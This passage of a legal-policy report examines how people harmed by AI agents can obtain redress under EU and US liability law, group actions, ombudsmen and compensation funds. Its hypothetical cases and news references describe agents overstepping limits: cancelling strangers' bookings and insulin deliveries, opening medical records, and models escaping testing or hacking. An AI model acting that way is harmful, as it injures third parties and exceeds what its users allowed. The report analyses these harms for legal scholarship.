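Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

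The exclusion of financial loss is probably the most important for AI agents, because so much of what they do involves bookings, purchases and accounts. ActuIA contrasts the Directive with an October 2026 warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. The Directive excludes the financial losses of strangers harmed by an agent as well as those of customers who chose to use one.

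The drafters kept the list short because a company that is liable without fault needs some idea of what it may have to pay for, and financial losses can spread almost without limit. The Directive also leaves other claims intact. The medical patient can still use the GDPR and the job applicant can use equality law, but the person whose savings disappear may have no comparable claim.

### Germany is ready and Austria is late

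EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for EU countries to write the Directive into national law. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October. The consultation on the draft ended on 12 November, and there was still no government bill on 4 December.

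Someone harmed in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, which may be difficult where the old law covers only physical goods. The victim could also sue the state for its delay, but few people would bring a second lawsuit over a loss such as deleted photographs.

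### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive together with an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive would still have required claimants to prove carelessness, but it would have made the rest of their case easier. Its main advantage was that it let national law determine which types of damage were covered, rather than restricting claims to injury, property and data. It could therefore have helped with discrimination and, in some countries, financial loss.

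One part would have let a court order the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, even before the victim sued, if the victim had first asked for it and been refused. If a company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care.

The other part of the proposal concerned causation. Suppose a company carelessly breaks a duty meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, and its AI system then causes that harm. The victim may be unable to prove that the system would have acted differently if the company had been careful. The proposal would have let the court presume this link if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where proof was excessively difficult. Private users would have had further protection. The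 presumption would usually have applied to the man whose agent cancelled the insulin only if he had materially interfered with how the agent worked.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement. Some governments and companies had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, wanted to continue.

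The withdrawal matters most to people whose harm falls outside the Product Liability Directive. They have to prove fault and causation under national law without the help the proposal offered. Even under the proposal, they would have received no compensation if everyone had been careful, and a lost place in a gym class would still not have counted as damage under German law.

### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

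In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally treated products as tangible things. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over software that helped New Jersey judges decide which defendants to release before trial. She said that a man released under this system had murdered her son. A federal appeals court rejected her product liability claim because the software was neither tangible nor sufficiently similar to a tangible product. Like many people harmed by AI agents, she had never dealt with the software's makers.

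More recent decisions are more favourable to victims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction should help people harmed by agents, because an action such as cancelling an order does not express an idea.

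The case later settled, so it did not establish that the company was liable. As of December 2025, no court had ruled on liability in the chatbot cases, according to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product liability defence. Even if courts accept that agents are products, most states do not allow strict liability claims for financial loss alone.

### Three bills in Congress

Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who defended the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules by telling Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the policy leaves open who would pay when a model goes rogue. Three proposals would give clearer answers.

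| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan |
| Who could bring a case | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Civil claimants and prosecutors | People harmed by agents, including third parties |
| Against whom | Developers and, in some situations, deployers | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
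| Standard | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Stage | Introduced in September 2025 | Made public around 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |

Of these, the U.S. Senate's ***AI LEAD Act*** covers the widest range of systems because it applies to AI systems generally. It makes developers strictly liable for dangerous defects, even to people who never bought the product. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of chatbots that harm children, and Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

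It also covers more kinds of harm than the EU Directive, including financial and reputational injury and some forms of emotional distress. Someone whose savings an agent gave away could have a claim. Someone whose records an agent read might also have one, if a court found the distress serious enough and accepted that they had standing.

Victims would still need evidence of a defect. To establish a design defect, they would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which makes the claim resemble negligence. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. The definition of a design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not treat them as separate from its product.

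The bill would affect private users more than its sponsors may have intended. It defines a deployer as anyone who operates an AI system, including for personal use. A deployer is normally liable only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable in its place. For example, someone who uses a failed start-up's agent to book gym classes could have to pay for harm caused by the start-up's mistake.

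The bill also has a gap for models that escape during testing, because its rules on defects refer to the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and an escaped test model has been neither sold nor distributed. It is also unclear whether companies such as Hugging Face could sue, because the bill covers harm to businesses but its list of who may sue mentions individuals and attorneys general.

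Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 29 September 2025. The bill had not become law by 3 August 2026, when Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills, listed only an act on intimate images as enacted. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

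The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called the bill upcoming at a hearing on 30 September, but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the next day that Hawley and Murphy had introduced it.

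Its standard, as Stanciuc describes it, avoids the main weakness of present hacking law, which depends on whether somebody intended the break-in. A prosecutor or victim would instead ask whether the developer had put reasonable limits on the model. That would suit the Hugging Face breach well, but it would not help a patient whose delivery an agent cancelled through an ordinary customer account.

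**The CLAIM Act**, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, comes closest to helping strangers specifically. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that they could claim damages. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, so the draft addresses Weil's worry about harm that is nobody's fault. How much it would help someone who loses only money would depend on which harms the final text covers. Trahan describes it as a discussion draft in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Sponsors normally invite comments on such drafts before introducing a bill.

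The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill for state or federal legislators. The institute argues that the most advanced AI faces almost none of the accountability that society demands of far less dangerous activities, and its bill would make the developers of such models strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other companies. Developers would no doubt object to paying for harm that no known precaution could have prevented. The usual answer is that the victim could not have prevented it either, and the developer can at least buy insurance and raise its prices.

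### The three test cases under the Directive

In the *waitlist case*, the customer could argue that an agent which experiments on other people's bookings is defective, and a court might even presume the defect. But the lost place is not an injury or damage to property. The customer might argue that the cancellation destroyed data, since the agent deleted a booking record, but the gym uses that record professionally.

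A patient who fell seriously ill after losing their place on a surgical waiting list could claim compensation from the developer without proving that anyone had been careless.

The *data-access case* fails because the Directive excludes breaches of privacy, and the agent neither destroyed nor corrupted any data. The stranger would have a claim only if the intrusion led to a medically recognised illness, which seems unlikely when nobody misused the records.

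In the *crowding-out case*, the learner's claim would fail even if the Directive covered every kind of loss, because the agents were not defective. They booked appointments quickly and followed the rules, as their users wanted.

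## Claims brought on behalf of a group

Suppose one company's agents perform 10 million tasks in a year, and 1% of those tasks each cost a stranger €40, for example by cancelling a booking the stranger had already paid for. If each mistake affects a different person, 100,000 people lose a total of €4 million. Bringing a claim costs €50, which is €10 more than a successful claimant would recover, so nobody sues and the company pays nothing.

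One joint case for all 100,000 people might cost €1 million, or €10 a person, which would leave each with €30. Separate cases would cost €5 million in total, more than the group's combined losses.

Preparing the joint case costs about as much for 20,000 victims as for 100,000, so at least 25,000 have to take part to cover the €1 million, or 50,000 if the chance of winning is one in two. The €50 is a simplification, because many European courts make the loser pay the winner's costs. Someone who sues alone would get the money back after winning, but has to advance it and may have to pay the company's lawyers after losing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, lists this poor balance of costs and benefits among the reasons consumers do not sue alone, along with uncertainty about their rights and a psychological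 reluctance to act.

### Opting in and opting out

In a US class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. A federal judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The group must be too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way, and the members must share at least one legal or factual question. Their representatives must have typical claims and protect the other members' interests. If the class wants damages, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. The lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so members pay nothing in advance. Australia has a similar procedure, which welfare recipients used against the government over Robodebt, its unlawful automated debt scheme.

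Members of a US class action for damages are included and bound by the result unless they *opt out*. In an *opt-in* system, the case covers only people who sign up. Opting in respects people's choice and prevents lawyers from settling claims for people who have never heard of them. But it works poorly for victims of AI agents, because few of them know that an agent was involved. If 1% of the 100,000 people in the example signed up, their claims would be worth €40,000, while the case would still cost about €1 million.

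Many American companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Non-customers who never accepted the terms can normally still join a class action.

### Consumer organisations as claimants

In a representative action under the EU Directive, the claimant is a *qualified entity*, a consumer organisation or public body that a member state has approved to bring such actions. To sue in another EU country, an organisation must be a nonprofit, have worked publicly for consumers for at least a year, and be independent of businesses with an interest in the case. Countries set their own conditions for domestic cases and may approve an organisation for a single case.

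The organisation can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without having any consumer sign up and without proving that anybody lost money or that the company was careless. It can also ask for redress, such as compensation, repair or a refund. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to a redress case or are included unless they opt out, but people living abroad must always opt in. The consumers are not parties and normally pay no costs. The organisation can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence.

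A case to stop a practice also suspends the time limit for the affected consumers' own compensation claims, which helps people who learn late that an agent harmed them.

Representative actions can be brought only for breaches of the EU laws listed in an annex to the Directive. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list, as point 68 according to the European Commission's *Article 110*, and has applied since 2 August 2026. A consumer organisation can therefore ask a court to stop a developer from breaking the AI Act, whereas an individual can only complain to an authority under Article 85. For now there is little to sue over, because the duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. The Directive also covers the listed laws only as far as they protect consumers' interests, and Article 110 does not specify which parts of the AI Act do. The ban on manipulative AI clearly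 does, but it is less clear that a duty to give technical documents to the AI Office does.

Someone who is not a party to the transaction can qualify as a consumer. The Directive defines a consumer as a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession, and it does not require a contract with the defendant. Its preamble includes data subjects among the people it protects, and they often have no contract with the company that holds their data. The gym customer who loses a place to somebody else's agent and the patient whose insulin delivery an agent cancels therefore very likely qualify.

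A freelancer does not qualify if an agent deletes their client files. Job applicants might not qualify either, because a court could regard looking for work as a professional purpose. Excluding them would be odd, because recruitment is among the AI Act's main high-risk uses. The defendant must be a trader, so an organisation could sue the developer, or a care home that ran the agent, but not someone who ran it at home.

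### Data protection and the Dutch law

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can ask a nonprofit to complain or sue for them, as 51 people did in the Good Law Project's case under the British version. The nonprofit can claim compensation for them if national law allows it. Article 80 also lets countries allow nonprofits to act without anyone's instructions, but not to claim compensation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20), the EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that a German consumer federation could sue over Facebook's handling of personal data without instructions from any user, and without identifying one whose rights Facebook had infringed. An organisation with evidence that an AI agent had opened thousands of medical records could likewise act before the patients knew about it.

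The GDPR is also on the Directive's list. Lawyers disagree about whether the limit in Article 80 prevents an organisation from using an opt-out procedure to claim GDPR compensation for people who never asked it to.

The Netherlands has one of Europe's broadest procedures for group claims. Since 2020, its collective action law, the WAMCA, has let nonprofit foundations and associations claim damages for a whole group. Dutch residents belong to the group unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The law is not limited to consumers or to a list of EU laws, so a foundation could also represent freelancers and job applicants. The foundation has to show that their claims are similar enough to decide together, that it has the money and expertise to run the case, and that the dispute has a sufficient connection with the Netherlands. If several organisations sue over the same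 events, the court chooses one to lead.

### *Lloyd v Google*

None of these procedures helps people who have no claim. The group in the example can recover €4 million only if each person has a right to recover their €40. If the law treats the €40 as pure economic loss and does not compensate it, the group would recover nothing even after joining 100,000 claims.

The Representative Actions Directive explicitly lets an organisation claim compensation only where EU or national law already gives consumers a right to it, and the AI Act gives none. The organisation would have to find the right elsewhere, such as in the GDPR, product liability law or a contract. It could not simply rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that, for most Charter rights, courts have not settled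 whether individuals can rely on them directly. The few exceptions include the right not to suffer discrimination.

The English case *Lloyd v Google* (2021) shows how a group claim can fail for this reason. Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012 for advertising. English procedure lets one person sue on behalf of others who have the "same interest", even if they don't know about the case. Lloyd suggested damages of £750 per user, or about £3 billion in total.

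Lloyd claimed the same sum for each of four million people, for the loss of control over their data. This avoided having to prove what Google had learned about each person and how each felt about it. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the data protection law of the time allowed compensation only for financial loss or distress, and a breach was not in itself either. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim their own damages afterwards. But that would have brought back the problem of the €50 claim, and the investors who paid for the case would have had no large award to share in.

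In *Prismall v Google* (2024), one patient sued on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose medical records a London hospital trust had passed to DeepMind, Google's AI company. Some files contained only trivial information, and some patients had made the facts public themselves. Because the claim treated all the patients alike, the Court of Appeal judged it by the weakest case in the group, which had no realistic chance of success.

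A German court could decide differently, because the Bundesgerichtshof treats losing control of one's data as damage in itself. Within weeks of that court's Facebook ruling, the federation of German consumer organisations brought a group case against Meta over the same data. A small change in what counts as damage can therefore matter a great deal to a group, even if it matters little to any one person.

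### One model and many kinds of harm

Members of a group must also have something in common. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of paying them less than men and promoting them less often. The US Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because they had not shown that a single company-wide policy caused the local managers' decisions.

People harmed by AI agents may struggle to bring a claim as a group because their cases can differ too much. Suppose a million agents run on one model, and one of them cancels a stranger's booking, another pays the wrong person and a third reads medical records. The victims can all blame the developer, perhaps for poor testing, but the users gave the agents different instructions, other companies added different safeguards, and the victims lost different things.

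Lawyers could improve their chances by defining the group more narrowly, for instance as everyone whose booking was cancelled without permission by an agent running on a particular version of the model. Their claims would all depend on whether that version tended to cancel strangers' bookings and whether the developer could have found out. A court could work out individual losses later. The lawyers would still have to find the members, and a booking system that records only a cancellation does not show which model the agent used.

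### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American test of a group claim over AI concerns recruitment software rather than autonomous agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its software. He did not sue the employers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that every employer turned him down, in one case in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied.

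Unlike most strangers harmed by AI agents, Mobley has a statutory right, because federal laws against workplace discrimination let individuals sue. Under the theory of *disparate impact*, Mobley does not have to prove intent to discriminate if a seemingly neutral practice significantly disadvantages a protected group.

These laws bind employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent, which here would mean Workday itself rather than its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

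At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the screening, and without the agency theory the vendor would apparently not be liable either. She thought the word "agent" was meant to close this gap. Her reasoning expands who can be sued, but it depends on a statute that already protects the applicant, and no similar statute protects people on a gym's waiting list.

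In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which resembles a class action but requires people to opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out Workday's objections that employers choose whether to switch on the AI features, that the effects may differ between employers, and that some applicants were not qualified for the jobs they wanted.

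Lin answered that all members shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage. She relied partly on *Dukes*, in which the Supreme Court had mentioned that a biased test for job applicants could unite a class. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

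The decision was preliminary. Mobley only had to make plausible allegations, and the ruling only allowed him to notify other applicants. But private claims had recently become more important. Three weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. Applicants who could only complain to an agency would have had little hope of a remedy.

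Joining took some effort because Workday did not want to reveal its customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* therefore proposed that applicants type in the employers' names. The deadline was 7 March 2026, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the law firms acting for the applicants. More than 15,000 people joined. Nobody knows how many were eligible, but if it was only 15 million, about one in a thousand joined.

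The applicants have had both setbacks and successes since then. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin said evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Most members of a group depend on lawyers they did not choose. In June, Workday won the right to withhold data from its own bias tests under attorney-client privilege. Later that month, the applicants kept their claims under California's civil rights law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that this law makes Workday answerable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. This should help a group whose members applied to hundreds of different employers.

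One legal weakness could end the age claim for all 15,000 members at once. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. If a higher court eventually sides with Workday, the members will have a well-organised case but no right to support it, like Lloyd's iPhone users.

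On 14 September 2026, the applicants asked Lin to certify classes as well. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability, and would include millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

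Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not the employer uses AI. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the applicants took from a Workday witness of 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The applicants need statistics showing that older people, for example, do worse when the AI is on. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

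The differences between the features are a better argument for Workday. Lin could respond by certifying a separate class for each feature. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The three test cases as group claims

The *data-access case* best suits a group claim, if the agent opened many people's records. The claimants could use the log to identify the members, the agent did the same thing to each of them, and the GDPR gives them rights. If a German court accepted that 10,000 patients had lost control of their data and awarded €100 each, the claim would be worth €1 million. In England, a claim for a uniform sum would probably fail, as it did in *Prismall*, because some files would contain nothing more private than a change of address. A US federal court would require every member seeking damages to have suffered a concrete injury.

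The *waitlist case* has only one victim. If agents running on the same model removed thousands of people from waiting lists, the victims would have a lot in common but no loss that most courts compensate. A European consumer organisation could still ask a court to stop the practice if the developer had broken a duty in the AI Act that protects consumers.

In the *crowding-out case*, the learners have almost everything in common, since they all wanted an appointment and lost it in the same way. But a representative action requires a breach of the law, and grouping 10,000 learners together doesn't create one if nobody has wronged any of them individually. Lin held that Workday's applicants could seek a court order because they had to compete on an unequal footing, which describes the learners' complaint well. The applicants, however, could rely on laws against discrimination by race, sex, age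 and disability, and those laws don't protect people for not owning an AI agent. The learners might do better if they could show that older or disabled people were much less able to use agents. They could then argue that the test centre's booking system indirectly discriminated against those people, and equality law would give them a right that the other learners lack.

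## Ombudsmen and compensation funds

A learner who cannot book a driving test because other people's AI agents took every appointment has no legal claim, alone or in a group. She may still be able to complain to an ombudsman, an independent complaint handler who can consider whether an organisation treated her fairly as well as whether it broke the law. Complaining is normally free and does not require a lawyer. Compensation funds remove a different obstacle, the need to establish blame, by paying people who have suffered a certain kind of harm.

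### Who may complain, and what the ombudsman can do

Some ombudsmen can order a bank to pay hundreds of thousands of pounds, while others can only publish a critical report. The table compares a public ombudsman, an industry scheme and the dispute bodies that the EU's Digital Services Act created for online platforms.

| | Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Dispute bodies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act |
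|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Anyone, though the office may turn away people with no real interest in the matter | Consumers and small businesses with one of several listed links to the firm | Users of a platform and people who have reported content to it |
| About whom? | Federal government agencies | Financial firms | Online platforms, except small ones |
| What evidence can it demand? | Documents and answers from officials | Documents and answers from the firm, with a court to punish refusal | None, so it relies on what the two sides send |
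| Does its decision bind? | No | Yes, on the firm, if the complainant accepts it | No |

A person harmed by somebody else's AI agent is often not a customer of the company she wants to complain about. This matters least with public ombudsmen. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman about an EU institution, even if the problem did not affect them. The office has begun to deal with AI. Its *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) concerns outside experts who use AI when they evaluate projects for EU funds. The ombudswoman asked the Commission to keep better records of this use but cannot force it to.

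The Financial Ombudsman Service mainly serves firms' customers, but some non-customers can also complain. If a firm pursues someone for another person's loan, that person can complain, which would help if a lender's AI agent had confused two people with the same name. Since 2019, people tricked into sending money to a fraudster have also been able to complain about the bank that received it, even if they are not its customers. Regulators can therefore open a scheme to non-customers when they see a need.

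Under the Digital Services Act, a woman who finds a fake picture of herself on a platform she has never used can report it. If the platform leaves it up, she can go to a dispute body at little or no cost and normally get a decision within 90 days. But these bodies review only platforms' decisions about content and accounts. None of the three could hear a complaint from the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

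### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals over government automation show how much an ombudsman without binding powers can achieve, although neither involved AI agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic, and in the Netherlands officials used risk-scoring software but made many of the harshest decisions themselves.

From 2016, the Australian government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while claiming. The government then told them they owed money unless they could prove otherwise.

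The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on Australia's Robodebt scheme in April 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people. The department agreed, but the report did not settle whether the debt calculation was lawful, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the ombudsman's investigation.

The scheme collapsed after people went to court. In November 2019, in a case Victoria Legal Aid ran for Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. In June 2021 a judge approved another A$112 million from a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

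The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance. If it suspected fraud or found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, it often demanded back the whole year's payments, which could total tens of thousands of euros. Its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped during a fraud investigation. He recommended an apology and compensation, but the government took more than two years to agree to compensate them. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the demands for full repayment for years and reversed its position only in October 2019.

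Members of parliament and journalists kept the affair in public view, partly by using the ombudsman's findings. After a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000. It resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Both reports helped document what had happened, and the Australian one improved some letters. Neither ombudsman could order a refund. That power might have ended both scandals earlier, but officials had misled the Australian ombudsman, who might have made a binding decision in the government's favour. The Australian and Dutch claimants at least had letters that named the agency and the sum, whereas a stranger harmed by an AI agent, such as someone who loses a booking to one, may have nothing to show an ombudsman.

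### What people receive after AI causes harm

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and organisations responded to 1,060 incidents involving AI, taken from a public repository that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. The researchers developed categories of response by studying 200 incidents themselves, then used a language model to apply the categories to the whole collection.

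In 51% of incidents, those responsible made a public statement, whether an apology, an excuse or a denial. Victims received compensation in only 65 incidents, or 6%. The study's 15% figure for remedies includes fines and dismissals, which do not pay the victim anything.

People who had not used the AI system themselves sued in 27 incidents and joined public protests in about six. The researchers found them in no other kind of response, such as changing a product's design or a company's policy. Users sued in 84 incidents, but this does not prove that non-users are less likely to sue, because the researchers did not count how many incidents harmed each group.

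The 6% is a rough figure. News reports miss private settlements, so some victims may have received money that wasn't counted, but companies also have less reason to compensate people when an incident never reaches the news. The language model agreed with the researchers on only 87% of the responses they checked, which is a large margin of error for something as rare as compensation. Few of these incidents involved autonomous agents, and compensation may be even harder to get when the victim has to find out whose agent it was.

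### An ombudsman for AI agents

In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) argue that AI regulation focuses too much on preventing harm. They see an ombudsman as a cheaper and faster alternative to court, especially for people who would never sue. They cite surveys in which consumers were reluctant to go to court even over serious financial losses.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed an AI ombudsman in 2023. The ombudsman would help people resolve complaints or direct them to the right regulator, and would tell the government what kinds of harm people reported. Pi and Proctor describe two ways to create such an office. Existing ombudsmen could hire AI experts, or a new ombudsman could specialise in AI and work with those who already cover banking, housing and other fields.

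Adding experts to existing ombudsman offices would be quicker than creating a specialised one, but it would leave the rules on who may complain unchanged. It would also suit agents badly because they can cause harm in more than one sector. The same agent may send a payment to the wrong person and cancel a stranger's gym booking. A specialised office could deal with both, but it would add another complaint scheme to a range that people already find confusing.

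Pi and Proctor give a Finnish case as an example of success. Police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify possible victims of child abuse without proper privacy safeguards, and Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and that Clearview erase the data. The office is an ombudsman mainly in name, since it is Finland's data protection authority and has binding powers under the GDPR. It also learned of the problem because the police reported it, so the victims did not have to discover it themselves.

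The closest official proposal comes from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single, independent AI body that people could contact with their concerns. The body would monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee's announcement does not mention a power to award compensation, so the body looks more like a regulator that takes complaints than an ombudsman.

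The reasoning of the Joint Committee on Human Rights still supports the case for an ombudsman. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that gaps between the existing regulators will leave people harmed by AI without redress, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. But the committee's proposals might do little about everyday agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee counts shopping and simple administrative tasks among the low-risk uses that would face lighter rules. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

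To help strangers harmed by AI agents, an ombudsman would need several powers that existing schemes have only in part:

- It can hear anyone whom an agent's act has affected, whether or not they are a customer.
- Developers and deployers have to join the scheme and pay for it.
- It can demand records from them and from the business where the agent acted, and can investigate without waiting for a complaint.
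- It can decide whether a company acted lawfully as well as fairly.
- Its decision binds the company if the complainant accepts it.

The power to start an investigation is especially important because many victims don't know that an agent was involved. An ombudsman who read about the gym incident could ask the booking company which customer had been first on the list and then write to them. The customer would not reliably have learned what happened through any other route considered so far.

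An ombudsman could also compensate people for losses that courts ignore. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is "fair and reasonable" and often awards modest sums for inconvenience. Companies might object to paying for harm that no court would recognise, but they would have a stronger objection to the cost of each case. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges firms about £650 for most cases. A developer facing a similar fee would rather pay a gym customer £50 than contest even an invented complaint. The ombudsman could discourage invented complaints by requiring people to contact the company first and provide evidence, such as a booking confirmation.

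The scheme would probably have to exclude private users, because it would be hard to justify making everyone with an AI assistant pay a levy and answer to an ombudsman. If a careful developer's agent then did harm only because of its user's instructions, there might be no one the ombudsman could order to pay.

### Funds that pay without finding fault

New Zealand has the best-known scheme that compensates people regardless of fault. Since 1974, its Accident Compensation Corporation has covered people injured in accidents, including visitors. It pays towards their treatment and generally replaces 80% of lost earnings. Employers, workers, motorists and taxpayers fund it. In return, people cannot sue for compensation for injuries the scheme covers.

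Under New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that an agent was steering would only have to show that she had been injured in an accident. She would not have to find out that an agent was involved, whose it was or what its logs contained. But the scheme does not pay for damaged property or purely financial loss, and it generally excludes illness. It might therefore reject a patient who fell ill because an agent cancelled her insulin delivery, though she could then still sue.

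*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability, which deters carelessness but requires victims to prove who caused the harm and how. The carrot is immunity from lawsuits for developers that accept outside audits or publish information about their systems. The net is a fund that pays victims without a finding of fault.

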